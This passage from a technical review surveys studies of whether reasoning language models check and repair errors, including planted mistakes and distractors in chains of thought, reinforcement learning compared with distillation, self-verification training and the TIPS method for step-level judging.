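*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, another open reasoning model. Both models often check their work after giving an initial answer. In DeepSeek-R1's solutions, this checking corrected only five wrong answers, and all five corrections changed the format rather than the reasoning. In QwQ's solutions, it corrected none and replaced three right answers with wrong ones.

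The study also sorted reasoning steps into 17 types. Most reflection was monitoring, such as confirming that a result matched an earlier one. Steps that identified the cause of a failure were much rarer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 calculated that a triangle in a geometry problem had an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for just part of that triangle. The model traced the contradiction to coordinates that were meant only for drawing the diagram, and started again without them.

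D'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for shifts in approach anywhere in a solution, including before the first answer. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with GRPO and collected more than a million solutions to MATH500 problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour sliding-block puzzles at successive stages of training. They counted a shift only if GPT-4o found both an explicit cue, such as "wait", and a substantial change of plan in the text.

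Shifts occurred in 6.31% of solutions and did not become more common with training. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of solutions with a shift and 32.7% of those without one. Harder questions explain some of this gap, since controlling for the question shrinks it from about 18 points to 8. The rest may arise because shifts, like rechecking in R1-Zero, come mainly in attempts that are already going wrong.

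Crosswords were a partial exception, with solutions that contained a shift right 20.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for those without one. The advantage appeared mainly when sampling was less random. After controlling for the question, it fell to about 3 points, which could be due to chance. The Rush Hour results are uninformative because the models almost never solved the puzzles.

The models had little room to recover from errors because they could write at most 750 tokens on a mathematics problem. By comparison, DeepSeek-R1-0528 used an average of 2,241 tokens on MATH500 before its first candidate answer. A model that changed its approach after 500 tokens might have run out of space. Training also raised the models' mathematics scores by only 4 to 8 points, so it is unclear whether shifts would stay as rare in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. For DeepSeek-R1, the study reports inconsistent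 shift rates on MATH500, at most 0.25% in one analysis and 4.96% in another.

#### Whether later solutions do harm

The studies disagree about the net effect of continuing after a first solution. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first solution with later ones in five models, on AIME 2025 and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They left out cases where both were right. In the rest, later solutions corrected a wrong answer 0.9% to 7.1% of the time and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 13.0% to 21.2% of the time.

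These percentages overstate the harm because they leave out the cases where the model did best. If Qwen3-8B's final accuracy on AIME 2025 was about 71%, as Kang and colleagues found, later solutions would have lowered it by about 3 points. That still conflicts with the 2.9-point gain they reported for the same model and benchmark. Different ways of counting may explain some of the conflict, since Kang and colleagues used the model's final answer, while a later solution in *FoE* may not be the one the model chose.

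The two studies agree more closely on how often models repair errors. In Jiang and colleagues' study, later solutions corrected about 1% to 8% of wrong first solutions. Kang and colleagues' results for AIME 2025 imply a net repair rate of 9% for Qwen3-8B and 3% for DeepSeek-R1-0528.

### The cost of unproductive reflection

Reflection that doesn't change the answer still uses computation and time. Kang and colleagues tried to save some of both by training a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer cut the number of tokens by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points. In a refined version, a second small model predicted which questions would benefit from reflection, and Qwen3-8B continued to its third candidate on those. This version cut tokens by 24.5% and lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. The largest drop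 was 5.0 points, on AIME 2025.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how serious an error would be. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%, or about a fifth more wrong answers. On MATH500, stopping at the first candidate halved the number of tokens but more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Reflection is therefore still useful even though it rarely corrects an answer, particularly on easy problems, where it removes many of the few errors that remain.

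Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove only the redundant part of reflection. A self-affirmation reflection restates or approves earlier work, usually after a correct step. The researchers labeled such passages with a language model, which agreed with their own labels 80.6% of the time. They also found that models tended to assign a lower probability to the first word of a self-affirmation than to the first word of other reflections. Resampling at these points often led the model to continue the solution instead of checking it.

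This suggested setting the probability of "wait" to zero whenever it fell below a threshold. With a suitable threshold for each of five models, solutions became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter, and average accuracy changed by no more than 0.7 points. The method needs no further training, unlike rewards designed to save tokens.

Raising the threshold also blocked uses of "wait" in which the model was more confident, and accuracy then tended to fall. For the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a threshold of 0.9 left accuracy on MATH500 unchanged but lowered it on AIME 2024 from 70.4% to 66.3%. That drop is about ten answers out of 240, so it could be partly chance. The smallest model's results also moved up and down by a point or two as the threshold rose. Still, the results overall fit the idea that many checks are optional, a minority are necessary, and the model's probabilities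 give some indication of which are necessary.

### When a second look repairs more

Prompting models to reflect can fix many more errors than their spontaneous checks do. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran Qwen2.5-1.5B a second time on each problem with an added instruction to reconsider. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gain was larger when the model was highly uncertain on its first attempt, as measured by the spread of its probabilities over possible next tokens. The second run also had a new token budget, which may have helped.

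The same counts imply that the second run corrected about 23% of wrong answers and changed about 23% of right ones to wrong. Accuracy rose because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by two to one. If these rates stayed the same, reconsidering every answer would lower the accuracy of any model that was right more than about half the time.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On questions of medium difficulty, prompted reflection helped when most or all of the model's candidate answers were wrong, and often did harm when half or more were right. On hard questions, it usually helped unless all the candidates were right. To decide when to reflect, a model would therefore need a reasonable estimate of whether its answer is wrong.

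The content of the reflection may matter too. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut the text off after that answer. When they prompted the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy, it reached the right answer in 43 cases. The models could therefore solve many of these problems, but it is unclear whether the richer reflection was responsible, because the researchers report no comparison with simply trying again. They also tested the prompt only on wrong answers, so it is unknown how often it would lead a model to change a right answer to a wrong one. In the newer model MiniMax-M2, spontaneous self-monitoring was more common in correct solutions than in incorrect ones, which was not the case in the two older models. This may mean that MiniMax-M2's checks are more useful.

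Models can explain an error and still repeat it. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions for a psychological test, explain why the rejected ones had failed, and try again. The proportion of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but the models repeated the same type of fault in 97 of 120 cases. Models marketed for reasoning did no better than the others. The task has no single right answer, and the reflection took place in separate prompts, so the result may not apply to mathematics transcripts.

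Timing made the largest difference in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. They inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that its earlier reasoning contained an error. The model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases while working on its first solution, but in only about 5% during later solutions. In most of the other cases, it changed the wording but kept relying on the faulty reasoning, or it left the error in place. Recovery may therefore be much more common before a model has settled on an answer, and counts of changed answers leave out that part of the transcript.

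## Whether trained models repair errors planted in their reasoning

Ordinary transcripts contain few errors to repair, so researchers often plant them, as Essential AI did in its pretraining tests. They insert a known mistake or an irrelevant passage into a partial solution and check whether the model still reaches the right answer. In the example of the baker's rolls, they could write "6 × 24 = 124" into the model's reasoning and see whether it ends with 49. Every attempt then contains a fault in a known place, and two differently trained models can face the same fault. (Planting errors in training examples, as Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) did in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, is a different experiment.)

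A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without repairing the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses. The model may correct the error openly, carry it forward to a wrong answer, or bypass it by reasoning correctly as if it were not there. In one example, the planted error is the claim that the Golgi apparatus produces a cell's energy, and a model that bypasses it goes on to reason about mitochondria.

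Models often seem to bypass planted errors, answering correctly without repairing their reasoning. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often answer correctly even when the planted error has corrupted their written reasoning. One of its tests hides the question while the model writes its final answer, leaving it only the flawed reasoning to work from. A model that fails this test but succeeds when it can see the question was probably ignoring the reasoning rather than repairing it. Most of the studies below count only final answers, so their recovery rates include bypassed errors.

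### Dead ends and distractors before and after reinforcement learning

Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, tested whether reinforcement learning improves recovery, first in mazes and then in mathematics. For the mazes, they fine-tuned two base models on 30,000 computer-generated solutions, then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 mazes, rewarding correct paths in a readable format. They placed each model at about 2,500 dead ends, where it could reach the goal only by reversing its last move, and measured the probability it gave to that move.

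Reinforcement learning raised the average probability of turning back at a dead end from 0.065 to 0.169 in SmolLM3-3B and from 0.007 to 0.154 in Qwen3-8B. These are large relative increases, but both models still usually failed to turn back. Qwen3-8B also improved unevenly. The number of dead ends where it had no chance of turning back fell from 2,422 to 1,824. At the other dead ends, roughly a quarter of the total, the average probability after training works out to about 0.57.

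The fine-tuning examples may explain why the models started so low. Computer-generated solutions normally go straight to the goal, and Wei and Kim proved that, on their graph, such examples do not teach a model to retreat efficiently. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the models a skill that better examples could also have taught.

A model may also turn back in a maze without noticing an error. In a cell with walls on three sides, the only legal move is back, so a model that had merely learned to avoid walls would also turn back more often. Walls were clearly a major problem for Qwen3-8B. It solved 7.6% of mazes before reinforcement learning and 13.0% after, but when Saha and colleagues blocked all illegal moves, the fine-tuned version solved 62.6% and the version with reinforcement learning only 39.2%.

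In another test, the researchers steered the models off the shortest path, where they could either take a slightly longer route or go back. The fine-tuned version solved 3.8% of these mazes and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 4.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Turning back more often at dead ends did not make the model clearly better at getting back on course.

For the mathematics test, Saha and colleagues took partial solutions to AIME problems and added a distractor, a step from the solution to a different problem. In one example, the problem asks for a sum of products, and the distractor solves a quadratic equation for c, a letter that appears nowhere in the problem. The model continues with the next term of the sum, ignoring the distractor rather than correcting it. The table shows how often models still reached the correct final answer after the distractor.

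| Model | Distilled version | Version with reinforcement learning | Gain in points | Starting point for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 7.7% | 13.2% | 5.5 | Distilled version |
| Gemma3-12B | 9.0% | 13.2% | 4.2 | Distilled version |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.0% | 14.4% | 7.4 | Base model |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 52.7% | 81.8% | 29.1 | Base model |

The largest gain is the least informative about what reinforcement learning adds. For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.5-9B, the table compares two alternative ways of training the same base model. Saha and colleagues also took the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen2.5-32B from another project, so the two versions of that model differ in more than the type of training. Only Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B had reinforcement learning after distillation, and their gains were about 4 to 6 points.

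These percentages are shares of all attempts, including those on problems the model could not solve even without a distractor. Without one, Gemma3-12B's accuracy was 23.6% before reinforcement learning and 26.4% after. With the distractor, it therefore kept about 38% of its right answers before reinforcement learning and 50% after, so the gain does not come only from solving more problems. But no copy of the distilled model received a similar amount of another kind of training for comparison, so more fine-tuning might have helped as well.

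The models also explored fewer approaches after reinforcement learning. Saha and colleagues sampled 128 continuations from each of 200 partial solutions and grouped those with the same mathematical meaning. The average number of groups fell by 2.3 in Qwen3-8B and by 8.0 in Gemma3-12B. A model needs an alternative to try after an error, so this loss could eventually limit recovery, although it did not prevent the gains in these tests.

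### A comparison with continued fine-tuning

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) test whether models can recover from a distraction planted in their reasoning. They cut off a model's reasoning at a chosen point and add "Wait. Let me think", followed by the opening fifth of the model's reasoning about a different question. To recover, the model must abandon the added passage and answer the original question. The main results cover 200 mathematics questions that each of the 15 tested models solved in eight out of eight ordinary attempts.

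The controlled experiment used small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on correct solutions by a larger model, AM-Thinking-32B. After 400 steps, further fine-tuning helped little. The experiment then compared copies trained with GRPO to copies fine-tuned for 100 more steps. GRPO improved recovery by 15.3% to 28.9%, while scores on ordinary problems rose by only 5.4% to 7.6%.

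This is better evidence than BODHI's that the type of training matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the reward. The GRPO copies also trained on their own attempts instead of another model's text, which could have made them steadier after a disruption. Li and Goyal suggest, but did not test, that GRPO helps because it exposes the model to failures and rewards recovery from them.

Two publicly released models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, show a similar effect. Their developers started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and used reinforcement learning on different sets of mathematics problems. The original model recovered in 60.6% of cases, DeepScaleR-1.5B in 82.4% and DeepMath-1.5B in 88.0%. The improvement extended to programming questions, where the rates were 40.6%, 65.1% and 74.6%, respectively.

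Reinforcement learning did not guarantee good recovery, however. AM-Thinking-32B, whose developers used both distillation and reinforcement learning, had the best mathematics scores of the 15 models but recovered in only 33.4% of cases. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, a distilled model, recovered in 98.4%. Models distilled from AM-Thinking-32B also recovered less often than those distilled from QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. All the training examples had correct answers, so some other feature of how a teacher writes evidently affects its students' recovery.

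### The same error in the user's text and the model's own

A model may fail to correct an error because it cannot recognise it, or because it does not check its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. The errors ranged from wrong answers to trivial questions, such as 1 + 1 = 3, to real mistakes in longer mathematical solutions. Tsui then calculated a "blind spot":

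blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time when the error was the user's and 20% when it was its own, its blind spot would be 75%. The average across 14 models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%. These models could correct many errors when the user made them but left the same errors alone in their own responses.

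Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. The chat model DeepSeek-V3-0324 averaged 56.7% correct answers, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 averaged 90.8%. Adding "Wait" after the error raised the chat model's accuracy to 90.2% without further training. Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without long reasoning, scored 89.4% with it and 4.5% without it. The same network can therefore repair planted errors or leave them uncorrected, depending on how its continuation begins.

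These comparisons do not show that an outcome reward removed the blind spot, because DeepSeek-R1's training also included examples of reflection, and Tsui found that examples alone had a large effect. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning texts, many with corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. In two Llama models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the blind spot was smaller by an average of 84.1%.

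A model can also have a small blind spot and still fail to repair many errors. On the longer solutions with real mistakes, the smaller distilled Llama had almost no blind spot, but it reached the right answer only 48.9% of the time when the mistake was in its own text and 49.1% when it was in the user's.

### One false step or a whole false start

Two studies seem to contradict each other about how well reasoning models recover. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports near-perfect recovery in most cases. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that unhelpful text could remove as much as 92% of a model's original accuracy.

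Much of the difference probably comes from how much of the reasoning the researchers changed. Von Recum and colleagues took a model's own correct reasoning, cut it at one of five points and usually altered or added only one step. They used 600 mathematics problems that all nine models had solved, and counted a model as robust if at least five of its eight continuations were right. The models were robust to faulty steps, invented mathematical facts, random characters and passages from Wikipedia. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was the least robust.

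Yang and colleagues instead began the model's reasoning with unhelpful text, so it had no correct work of its own to return to. Each of their incorrect texts was a complete attempt at the question, ending in a wrong answer. The transcript studies found that models seldom change an answer once they have stated it. The problems in Yang and colleagues' test were also harder on average, because the researchers dropped any question that a small model solved in all five attempts.

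Li and Goyal's results support this explanation. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 recovered in 21.0% of cases when the distracting passage came at the start, but in 88.5% when it came four-fifths of the way through. Keeping just the first paragraph of the model's original reasoning raised the 21.0% to 74.5%. That paragraph usually restates the question, so many failures at the start may come from losing track of the task rather than from missing a mistake.

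#### Which kinds of text do most damage

Yang and colleagues compared four kinds of unhelpful text: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and incorrect reasoning about the right question. When asked to judge such text, most models easily recognised rambling and irrelevant reasoning but struggled to recognise incorrect reasoning. Models did not always recover from the kinds they could recognise. Irrelevant reasoning was among the most damaging kinds when it appeared in a model's own output, even for models that identified it almost perfectly.

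Larger models did worse than smaller ones when the irrelevant passage was short. Among the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the smallest was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest in this test. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures, and in 28 it continued in the style of the irrelevant passage. In 29 it re-examined its work at least once, but it checked only details within the irrelevant reasoning, not whether it was answering the right question.

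When the planted text was incorrect reasoning or a full-length solution to the altered question, adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half its normal level. Instructing models to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

By contrast, von Recum and colleagues found that on logic problems, adding "Wait" after a single wrong step improved their robustness measure by less than one percentage point, because the models already recovered well. Adding it after the start of an unrelated line of reasoning improved the measure by 7 to 21 points.

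Recovery also takes extra computation. Inserting one wrong step lengthened the reasoning by about 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models, and inserting an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia lengthened it by at least 50% in all nine.

Von Recum and colleagues regard expressions of doubt, such as "let me check", as central to recovery. These expressions became more frequent immediately after most insertions and were slightly more common in attempts that succeeded. When another model paraphrased the reasoning in a more assertive style, they fell to about half their normal rate, the continuations usually became shorter and accuracy dropped. The experiment does not show that reduced doubt caused the drop in accuracy, because paraphrasing also changed many other features of the text. Recovery also depended on general ability. When a different model took over after the insertion, QwQ-32B recovered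 in 97% to 99% of cases, whichever model had written the earlier reasoning, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in only 65% to 68%.

### Whether planted errors resemble a model's own

A model's own errors would be a better test than planted ones, but they are hard to study. As Yang and colleagues point out, researchers would have to find, and even define, every point at which the model's reasoning goes wrong. Planting errors avoids this problem, but planted errors may be easier to notice. They may be text the model would almost never produce, while its own mistakes are usually text to which it assigned a fairly high probability.

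In *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), five models continued their own answers and one another's, and each model was most certain about the next token when continuing its own. This effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. In OLMo-3 32B, it appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning increased it.

Models may react to planted errors because the text is unfamiliar, which complicates comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning. If training makes a model more sensitive to text it did not write, it may recover from planted errors more often without getting better at finding its own. Von Recum and colleagues give an example in which a model read a correct step written by another model, wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill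 Awareness in Large Language Models* that some frontier models can report that text was inserted, or drift back to their usual answer without reporting it.

One result suggests that the source of the text matters less than this. Li and Goyal repeated their test with distracting passages from other models, and recovery changed by less than five percentage points in 14 of the 15 models tested. But in both versions the passages were about a different question, so they were out of place regardless of which model wrote them.

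Models seem to have more trouble correcting their own errors than planted ones. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistake as if a user had written it. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The tests with planted errors had suggested that models can correct errors but mostly fail to use that ability, but there is no sign that they had the ability to correct most of the errors Tsui collected. Essential AI also found, in tests during pretraining, that models corrected planted errors more readily than their own.

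A model's internal activations may still contain information about its own mistakes. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether a model's solution was correct. Given one right and one wrong solution, the classifier scored the right one higher about 95% of the time, and about 85% for a model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. The models' stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

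Yuan and colleagues could not use this signal to correct the errors. The signal may not mark particular mistakes, since the classifier already ranked 79% of pairs correctly after the first reasoning step. The classifier could have been detecting that a question was hard for the model before any mistake had occurred.

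## Whether training on answers also trains checking

Recovery depends on telling a wrong step from a right one, and researchers disagree about whether training a model to solve problems builds that ability. Feng and colleagues found that a model became better at judging steps when it was trained only to reach right answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found little such improvement, but report that training a model only to judge its answers also made it better at solving problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* describes TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision), a method that rewards a model for its verdict on a whole solution. The model also learns to locate the wrong step.

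### Strong solvers as judges of steps

Feng and colleagues and the TIPS study both use ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematics problems from school to olympiad level. A model judging a solution must identify the first wrong step or mark the solution as error-free. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a model that approves everything scores zero. On the school problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every error-free solution but located the first error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 26.8.

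With no training for this task, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 83.5 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 83.7. The best process reward model tested, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, averaged 78.3, and the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 49.3. Feng and colleagues credit reinforcement learning, but imitation may explain much of the result, since a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own, scored 76.7.

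They also tested whether models judge better on problems they can solve. DeepSeek-R1 judged 82% of solutions correctly when it could solve the problem and 69% when it could not. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 73% and 31%. In all four models tested, a chi-square test found a link between solving and judging that was very unlikely to be due to chance. But hard problems are more difficult both to solve and to judge, so the link could appear even if practice at solving did not improve judging.

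Feng and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base to solve mathematics problems and tested its judging on ProcessBench during training. Accuracy and judging improved together, but on the two easier problem sets judging rose sharply in the first 80 steps, ahead of accuracy. They take this to mean that the model learned to recognise sound reasoning before it could produce it. However, part of the early rise could come from the base model learning to follow the judging instructions, and they did not test this with a second run using a different reward.

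Models may also judge a solution partly by solving the problem again and comparing results. When Feng and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct its own solution to consult, its average score rose from 45.1 to about 58.8. (The paper prints 63.9, which does not match the four scores it reports.) Giving QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 their own solutions slightly lowered their scores. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning had already taught those two models to judge reasoning. Another possibility is that reasoning models work out their own answer while judging, so a second copy adds nothing.

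### Ranking a model's own answers

A good judge can raise accuracy without further training by picking the best of several attempts. Feng and colleagues sampled up to 64 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 on three mathematics contests with 18 to 30 problems each. They compared the solution scored highest by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model (PRM), with the most common answer among the samples. Over 24 combinations of model, contest and sample size, the PRM tied with this majority vote 17 times, lost five times and won twice. Most of the differences were a single problem. The PRM added almost nothing for these models, but the evidence that it did worse than voting is weak.

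Having each model rank its own solutions instead, a method called Self-PRM, beat majority voting in 13 of the 24 combinations and tied in the rest. The wins were also by only one or two problems.

On hard problems, the models approved many wrong solutions. QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions to one problem, but only two of the 55 were right. Three of the 64 were right, so a random pick from all 64 was slightly more likely to be right than a random pick from the approved ones. Over the 12 hard problems listed for QwQ-32B, 3.4% of approved solutions were right, compared with 2.3% of all its solutions. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures over 14 problems were 18% and 12%. R1's approved solutions were right more often than QwQ-32B's mainly because more of R1's solutions were right overall, though Feng and colleagues suggest that stronger solvers judge themselves more reliably.

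In their NeurIPS abstract, Feng and colleagues dropped their preprint's conclusion that process reward models (PRMs) may not be essential and instead called for "combined training with process supervision".

### Training a model only to judge its own answers

Chen and colleagues trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 chat models with 1,000 steps of GRPO on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for right answers. The other copy wrote solutions, which a program marked right or wrong, and was rewarded only for judging them correctly. Its training batches held equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it could not score well by always giving the same verdict.

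The table shows how accurately each copy judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and how accurately it solved problems from six benchmarks.

| Model size | Judging, before training | Judging, after solving practice | Judging, after judging practice | Solving, after solving practice | Solving, after judging practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
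| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

The results for the two smaller models fit the claim that practice at solving problems does not teach a model to judge answers. But in the largest model, practice at solving problems improved judging almost as much as practice at judging did.

The solving columns lack scores for the untrained models, so they do not show how much either kind of practice helped. In a separate test using majority voting over repeated samples, the smallest model averaged 23.1% on four benchmarks before training, 23.4% after solving practice and 25.1% after judging practice. Voting can hide gains in consistency, but solving practice seems to have taught the model little about solving, so its results are a poor test of whether better solvers become better judges.

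The 7-billion-parameter model also wrote much shorter solutions after judging practice, averaging 1,152 tokens compared with 4,458 after solving practice. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to check its work only when something was likely to be wrong. Another possibility is that solving practice made solutions longer. The two explanations are hard to separate without knowing how long the model's solutions were before training.

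#### A larger model, and both kinds of practice together

*JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model averaged 74.0% on five mathematics benchmarks before reinforcement learning, 76.1% after solving practice and 75.9% after judging practice. Judging practice therefore improved solving almost as much as solving practice did, but it hardly shortened the solutions.

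The model did best when it trained first on judging and then on solving. After 145 steps of judging and 105 of solving, it reached 79.8% accuracy and used 14,800 tokens per solution, compared with 23,400 after 250 steps of solving alone. Words such as "but" and "wait" became rarer during the solving stage, while accuracy rose.

Chen and colleagues had less success with putting judging first. Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.7% that way, about the same as with solving practice alone. Alternating between judging and solving worked better, raising the averages of their three models, from smallest to largest, by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points over solving practice alone. For the 3-billion-parameter model, judging practice alone did as well as alternating. Combining both rewards in every step lowered the largest model's average to 37.2%. The extra judging also takes more computation. The Chinese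 company Meituan adds a judging phase when a large model's progress stalls, and its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes faster learning as a result.

One of Chen and colleagues' experiments comes close to measuring error recovery. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems to include mistakes, then let the trained models continue. The model trained on judging reached the right answer more often than the untrained model, while training on solving helped only marginally. Li and Goyal found larger gains after GRPO, but those involved passages about a different question, which a model can abandon without finding a wrong step.

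### A judge of steps from verdicts on whole solutions

In TIPS, the model reads a problem and a finished solution, reasons about the solution in writing, labels each step right or wrong, and gives a verdict on the final answer. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Suppose the solution miscalculates 6 × 24 as 124 and so gets 124 − 95 = 29 rolls left. A response that recomputes the product will probably reach the right verdict. If it does, GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the recomputation and the step labels.

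*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports large gains from training on only 3,200 solutions, each labelled right or wrong as a whole. The ProcessBench average of Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes long reasoning, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The chat version's average rose from 63.8 to 77.7. The 85.2 is higher than the score of every trained PRM in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters, but lower than the 87.9 of OpenAI's o1-mini.

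Most of the gain depended on written reasoning. When the chat version had to give its labels immediately, training raised its ProcessBench score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it could reason first. But the reasoning was not always sound. Two annotators checked the trained chat version's work on 60 solutions. It located the first error correctly in 47 of them and explained the error accurately in 38 of those.

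#### What the bound guarantees

The study supports the method with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Z is the reasoning that the judge writes.
- Y is the list of true labels for the steps, and D is the true label, right or wrong, for the whole solution.
- R is the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason.
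- P_e is the probability that the verdict is wrong.
- H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about D that remains once R is known, and H(D | Y, R) is what remains once the step labels are known too.
- H_b(P_e) is the entropy of an event with probability P_e, which is −P_e log₂ P_e − (1 − P_e) log₂(1 − P_e).
- I(Z; Y | R) is mutual information: the number of bits by which reading Z reduces the uncertainty about Y, given R.

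The proof starts from the fact that the verdict depends only on R and Z. If the verdict is usually right, R and Z together must leave little uncertainty about D, at most H_b(P_e) by Fano's inequality. Z must therefore supply at least H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) bits about D. Some of this information might be unrelated to the steps, but that part is at most H(D | Y, R), the uncertainty about D that the step labels leave. The rest must be about the steps.

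Suppose half the solutions are right, R contains no information about which ones, and the step labels determine the outcome. The bound is then 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits if the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and 0.12 bits if it is wrong 30% of the time.

The bound cannot exceed one bit, because D has only two values, but identifying the first wrong step among ten equally likely candidates takes about 3.3 bits. Reasoning could satisfy the bound by revealing only that some step was wrong, not which one, so the evidence that TIPS locates errors comes from the experiments. The bound also gives no estimate of how much training is needed, unlike the theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*.

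#### When the effect weakens

The study gives four conditions under which rewarding verdicts should teach less about steps. The first three each correspond to a term in the bound:

1. The model can guess the verdict without reasoning, so H(D | R) is small.
2. Training fails to make the verdicts accurate, so H_b(P_e) stays large.
3. The correctness of the steps says little about the outcome, so H(D | Y, R) is large.
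4. The model is too weak to express what it needs as faithful step-by-step reasoning.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, so it seems to have learned a shortcut to correct verdicts. A version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a stronger tendency to check steps and improved on both measures. The study suggests stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to shorten.

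Agent tasks fit the third condition. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, even if every action it took was reasonable. After training on 2,905 agent records, three Qwen3 models became better at finding the first wrong action, but their average accuracy rose only from 42.5% to 45.0%, from 43.7% to 49.1%, and from 41.5% to 46.0%. The results also varied by task, with the third model gaining 17.2 points on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, and losing 3.2 on HotpotQA's multi-step questions.

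### Why the results differ

The largest difference is that TIPS gives its outcome reward for the model's verdict on someone else's solution, rather than for solving problems. Its success shows that a model can learn to judge steps without step labels, but does not show that training a model to solve problems is enough to teach this.

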